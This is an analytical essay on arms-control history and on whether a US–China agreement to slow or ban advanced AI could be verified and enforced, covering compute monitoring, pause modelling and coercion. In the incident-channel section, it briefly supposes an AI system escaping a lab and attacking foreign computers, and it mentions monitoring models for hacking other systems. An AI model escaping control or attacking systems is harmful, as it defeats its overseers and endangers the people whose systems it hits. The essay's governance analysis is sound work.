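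Fear of retaliation explains more of the record on gas. Italy, Japan and Iraq used it mainly against people who could do little in return, while Germany and Britain, which could have gassed each other's cities, did not. Low military value also fits these cases, since gas works best against people without masks. Neither explanation covers every case. Japan could have done little to retaliate if the United States had used gas against its troops dug into the Pacific islands in 1945, but the United States kept President Roosevelt's public promise not to use gas first.

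A taboo may also be weaker than it looks. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians, if the alternative was an invasion expected to kill 20,000 Americans. Leaders may feel more restraint than voters, but few have faced such a choice.

There are too few bans to separate these causes with confidence, and they reinforce each other. Officers who never expect to use a weapon do not train with it, so it becomes less useful and easier to condemn. Great-power pressure matters most where the weapon is valuable, as with nuclear arms. Taboo and fear of retaliation seem to prevent use better than they prevent secret preparation, since the Soviet Union built germ weapons for two decades without using them in a war.

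### Did rivalry help?

Hawks argue that a rival agrees to limits only when it faces losing the race. The Washington treaty supports this view. In 1916 the United States had begun building a fleet that Britain could not afford to match, and by 1921 Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. The Americans offered to scrap many of their own ships, including unfinished ones, and got limits on the British and Japanese fleets in return. Congress was also reluctant to pay for the American fleet, which was another reason to trade it away.

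In another case, the Soviet premier dismissed limits on missile defences in 1967, but his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, after the United States had begun to build its own defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses this treaty to argue that successful limits have usually served several purposes at once. Some supporters wanted disarmament, others stability, and others an advantage over the rival. Negotiations therefore do not prove that rivals have become friendlier.

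The same years provide a counterexample. The United States was the first to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, and did not trade this lead away. The Soviet Union copied the idea within a few years, which left both sides less secure. Germ weapons and blinding lasers are also counterexamples, since in both cases the United States gave up its programme before or while the treaty was being negotiated.

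A build-up seems to have helped when it produced something costly and visible that its owner was willing to give up. Where one side wanted to keep its lead, the build-up only gave the other side a level to match. Rivals have also found it easier to limit third parties than themselves, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading AI powers might similarly work together to keep military systems recognisable, because each wants to see what the others have.

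### Autonomous weapons

The latest attempt at a ban concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. States have discussed them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also covers blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

States made some progress before the November 2026 review conference. According to a UN transcript, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether they would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed that the conference open the negotiations.

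The conference ended on 21 November without doing so. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and in the end it refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but admitted that the glass could look half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

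The United States also opposed binding rules and had proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. But Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats said the American delegates had sought a compromise and the Russians had not. China and Iran were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 lists them among those that preferred a voluntary deal.

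Judging by earlier bans, a ban on autonomous weapons has poor prospects. Blinding lasers offered armies little, whereas the leading military powers have invested heavily in autonomous weapons. Violations would also be hard to detect, because a drone that waits for a person's approval before striking can look exactly like one that does not, and software can change one into the other. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like this, states should limit conduct instead of possession. The Geneva Protocol did that with gas. But a gas attack is usually recognisable afterwards, while investigators may be unable to tell from a drone's wreckage whether anyone approved the strike.

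The states that want a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without Russia or the United States, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stronger rules sooner. But countries on Russia's border would then have to decide whether to give up a weapon that Russia keeps, as Finland and Poland had to with landmines in 2025, and this weapon may matter far more than mines.

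## Could an agreement to slow or ban advanced AI hold?

An agreement to slow or stop advanced AI would achieve little without the United States and China, because their companies build nearly all of the strongest models. By contrast, most countries could give up landmines without waiting for either of them. Neither government has agreed to slow AI development, though the heads of the leading American labs now say they want to slow down.

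### The proposals of 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that they wanted the ability to slow down later and were not calling for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among AI leaders that development might soon need to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

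Dario Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step way out of the race. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so they could confirm it was keeping its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step alone, and Amodei says it has begun working with such evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give them access too. Elon Musk also backed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back the release of new capabilities. Holding back releases would do little about a race inside the labs, where AI already helps build its successors.

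In November Amodei outlined American legislation to go with the plan. Labs would have to assess risks, let outsiders test and audit their models, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit speed, for example by making a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a pause. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that it can be built safely.

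Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of these had become law by early December, and President Trump could veto any that passed.

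The US government has already held back some American models without a new law. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that officials relied on powers not designed for frontier AI and that the companies had no due process. It wants Congress to fix this soon.

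### An accord that leaves speed alone

The one agreement that the American companies have signed is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
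- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump's "super intelligence" accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though he called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

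Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose how much of its computing power to spend on capability and gains as much as before by getting ahead. Audits could make the race less dangerous by prompting more safety work, although labs in the model respond by going faster. Writing the four layers into law would force companies to keep them, but each company would still set its own speed.

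This conclusion is only about the incentive to race, because the model doesn't measure the quality of the audits. Good auditors might catch a dangerous AI system before it did harm. But companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, so rivals would learn little about whether anyone else was being careful. A shared limit on the speed of development would need the government's help, partly because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could break competition law.

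### What Washington and Beijing say

At the signing, Trump again described AI as a race. He said there would be a winner and a loser, and that "you're probably not going to have a second place" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

Beijing also fears coming second, because if everyone slowed down together, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's call as a way to hold back China's AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The attack is propaganda, but Amodei does want the United States to keep its lead, and his plan combines talks with China and continued export controls.

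China's leaders also worry about losing control of the technology. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and reached modest agreements on AI. In Washington in September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks. According to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.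 Neither country accepted any limit on developing AI, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the United States tightened its rules on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips.

A channel for reporting AI incidents could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the channel would carry only what each government chose to report, so neither could use it to tell whether the other was racing.

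### What inspectors could check

Computing power is the most promising thing to monitor. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains how this could work, drawing on a treaty that his colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025. Governments would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to make sure none went elsewhere. Devices attached to the chips would check for forbidden training. Each country would let the others verify these measures.

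The plan concentrates on training because training needs far more hardware than running a finished model. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. A site with 100,000 chips uses roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide from satellites or anyone who can see the power lines.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What they might miss |
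|---|---|---|
| Where new chips go | Watch the few factories that make them | Stockpiles from before the agreement |
| Where existing chips are | Sales records, satellite images, visits | Smuggled chips and military sites |
| What the chips are doing | Monitoring devices, visits | Tampering, or training spread over many small sites |
| Whether anyone is finding cheaper ways to train | Interviews with researchers, spying | Secret government research |
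| Whether a dangerous model still exists | No reliable method | Copies on ordinary disks |

The last two rows are the most serious. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. About 40 chips would be enough after five years if the requirement fell threefold each year, and three chips would be enough after two years if it fell sixtyfold each year. Inspectors can't watch every group of 40 chips in the world, so a ban that lasted more than a few months would also have to restrict research.

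Research is much harder to monitor than hardware. For now, few people can do frontier AI research, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. AI systems that could do the research themselves would make that recruitment unnecessary.

A model that already exists is even harder to control. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, so a country that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it had kept no copy. Inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips that could run it.

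AI is a poor fit for the conditions that helped past bans hold. Blinding lasers were easy to give up because armies did not need them, but governments expect AI to be extremely valuable, including to their armies. AI's military and civilian uses also look alike.

The closest precedent is nuclear technology, where inspectors track enriched uranium, a scarce material, instead of trying to judge what a government intends. Inspectors could track advanced chips in the same way, since only a few factories can make them. But a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the army at once, so an inspector there could learn far more secrets than one in a uranium plant. Coe and Vaynman think this problem prevents many arms control deals. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch their chips off and let rivals confirm it. Inspectors would then learn little about the work inside the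 data centres, but everyone would lose the benefits of the AI already running there.

### How long a pause could last

Monitoring helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how long a pause between two countries could last if one is six months ahead of the other.

The leader would have some time even if it paused alone. At first, the follower in the example gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. It learns less as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This weakens Amodei's rule that a country can slow down only by as much as its lead.

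But some American rules could backfire if China kept racing. Two rules in the model, a monthly cap on risk and a delay before labs use new models for research, make the leader's own AI safer but raise the risk for the world. Both slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI too. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is similar, so it would be safer if China took part.

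If both countries pause, each has to detect the other's cheating in time to restart its own programme. The time available shrinks during the pause, because both keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years.

If inspectors had a 20% chance of discovering a secret project each month, they would discover 93% of such projects within a year but only 74% within six months. To discover 93% within six months, they would need a 36% chance each month.

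Countries will pay for better monitoring only as long as it costs them less than they gain from the pause. In Gan's example that point comes after about 19 months:

| Terms of the pause | How long it can last |
|---|---|
| Original example | 19 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 26 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

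The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and start again in 2040. No single change in the table would sustain a pause for all five years. An agreement that also limited new chips should last longer, because new chips shorten the warning time.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because they rest on invented national payoffs and monitoring costs. They may also be too optimistic, because the model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Even where a pause can last, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so the two countries still have to trust each other enough to start one.

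### Would pressure bring China to an agreement?

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, then drop that threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

An invented example shows when this could work. Suppose that racing freely is worth 10 to China, a mutual slowdown is worth 8, racing while the United States throttles it is worth 6, and slowing down but being throttled anyway is worth 4. Without the threat of throttling, China races. With the threat, it prefers a mutual slowdown, but it accepts the deal only if it thinks the United States is more likely than not to keep its word. China therefore has to believe both the threat and the promise not to throttle it if it slows down.

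American policy does not yet include that promise. The United States could use its battleships to get a naval treaty in 1922 because it was willing to scrap them. Today it treats its chip controls as a national security matter and will not bargain over them. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in September that such controls were "off the table" in trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The controls may slow China down, but because Washington won't trade them, they give China no reason to slow down voluntarily.

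The threat may also be weakening. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign companies' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. If Chinese suppliers can replace most of what the United States withholds, Washington has less to offer in return for a slowdown.

Critics of pressure think it confirms Beijing's suspicions. When Washington threatened to punish Chinese firms for copying American models, Beijing promised "all necessary measures", though it had protested only mildly against new tariffs, according to Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions*. China could also apply pressure of its own by again restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs.

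Chinese officials may not see Cold War arms control as a success. A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recalled telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who sees arms control as a step towards defeat will probably take a threat to throttle China as proof of that view.

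The evidence as of 2026 is inconclusive. The two governments set up their incident channel while most American controls were in force, so pressure hasn't prevented small agreements. It also hasn't produced a limit on development, but nobody has yet tried the trade that Goldstein and Salib propose.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, instead propose an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and firms would cooperate to keep military AI recognisable. Companies would have to take part because they design the systems and could build in differences that inspectors could see. The cartel would then put pressure mainly on outsiders, much as the superpowers pressed other countries to give up nuclear weapons while keeping their own.

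A cartel would suit China better than permanent second place, because China would help set the rules. But members of a cartel can usually gain by cheating, and China and the United States regard each other as the main threat. Countries outside the cartel could also complain, as China now does about the United States, that talk of safety protects a monopoly.

### What would happen to a country that refused

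A strict ban needs a way to deal with countries that refuse to join. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few of them. But if they acquired enough untracked chips, they could do a forbidden training run, and the ban would fail. Supporters of a ban therefore rely on coercion in the end, as hawks do. Anyone who opposes MAIM because it could mean bombing data centres has to decide what a treaty should do about a secret data centre in a country that refuses inspection.

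The two kinds of coercion can still differ in important ways:

| | Does the enforcer accept the same limit? | Can others know the limit in advance? | Who decides that someone has broken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | No | Yes, but it often changes | The United States |
| MAIM | There is no agreed limit | Only vaguely | Each state for itself |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not the five recognised nuclear powers | Yes | The IAEA's board and the UN Security Council |
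| A strict AI treaty | Yes | Yes | Its members, after inspections |

A country enforcing an AI agreement is more credible if it follows the agreement itself. If the United States bombed a foreign data centre while racing to build superintelligence, other countries would assume that it was trying to win the race. If it had stopped its own training and let Chinese inspectors confirm this, it would have much less to gain by inventing a violation, and other countries would have more reason to support it.

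If the United States and China accepted the same limit on training, the United States would still have better models, more chips and more experience. The Soviet Union objected to a similar imbalance in the Baruch Plan in 1946, and Japan left a naval treaty that had held it to 60% of the American fleet. China would probably want an agreement that let it catch up first.

Cheating would be harder to deter if the follower had as much computing power as the leader. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind could then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement that China considered fair could therefore be harder to police than one that kept it behind.

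Advance notice helps too, because a government can avoid an attack by staying below a limit it knows. But a clear limit does not stop a rival from suspecting secret violations. The United States invaded Iraq before UN inspectors had finished their work, and Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when its enemies bombed its nuclear plants. Advance notice might also lead governments to stockpile chips before a ban begins.

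Military enforcement would be plausible only against weaker countries. The United States and China could each veto action by the UN Security Council, and a strike by one on the other would risk nuclear war even if a treaty authorised it. In Gan's model, a country that catches the other cheating resumes its own development instead of attacking. That threat is much easier to believe than a threat of war, but carrying it out restarts the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

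An agreement between the two countries would depend mainly on whether each could detect cheating by the other and catch up. Together, they could put heavy pressure on everyone else, especially by restricting the supply of chips. If one tried to enforce a ban before the other had joined, the effort would look much more like an attempt to win the race.

The timing of an agreement also affects how much force it would take to enforce. Barnett thinks governments could reverse a refusal to allow inspections, but would find it almost impossible to undo the discovery of cheaper training methods or the release of a dangerous model. After such a release, inspectors would need access to far more places, and more countries would have reason to keep them out. Counting chips now would cost little and would not commit anyone to a ban.
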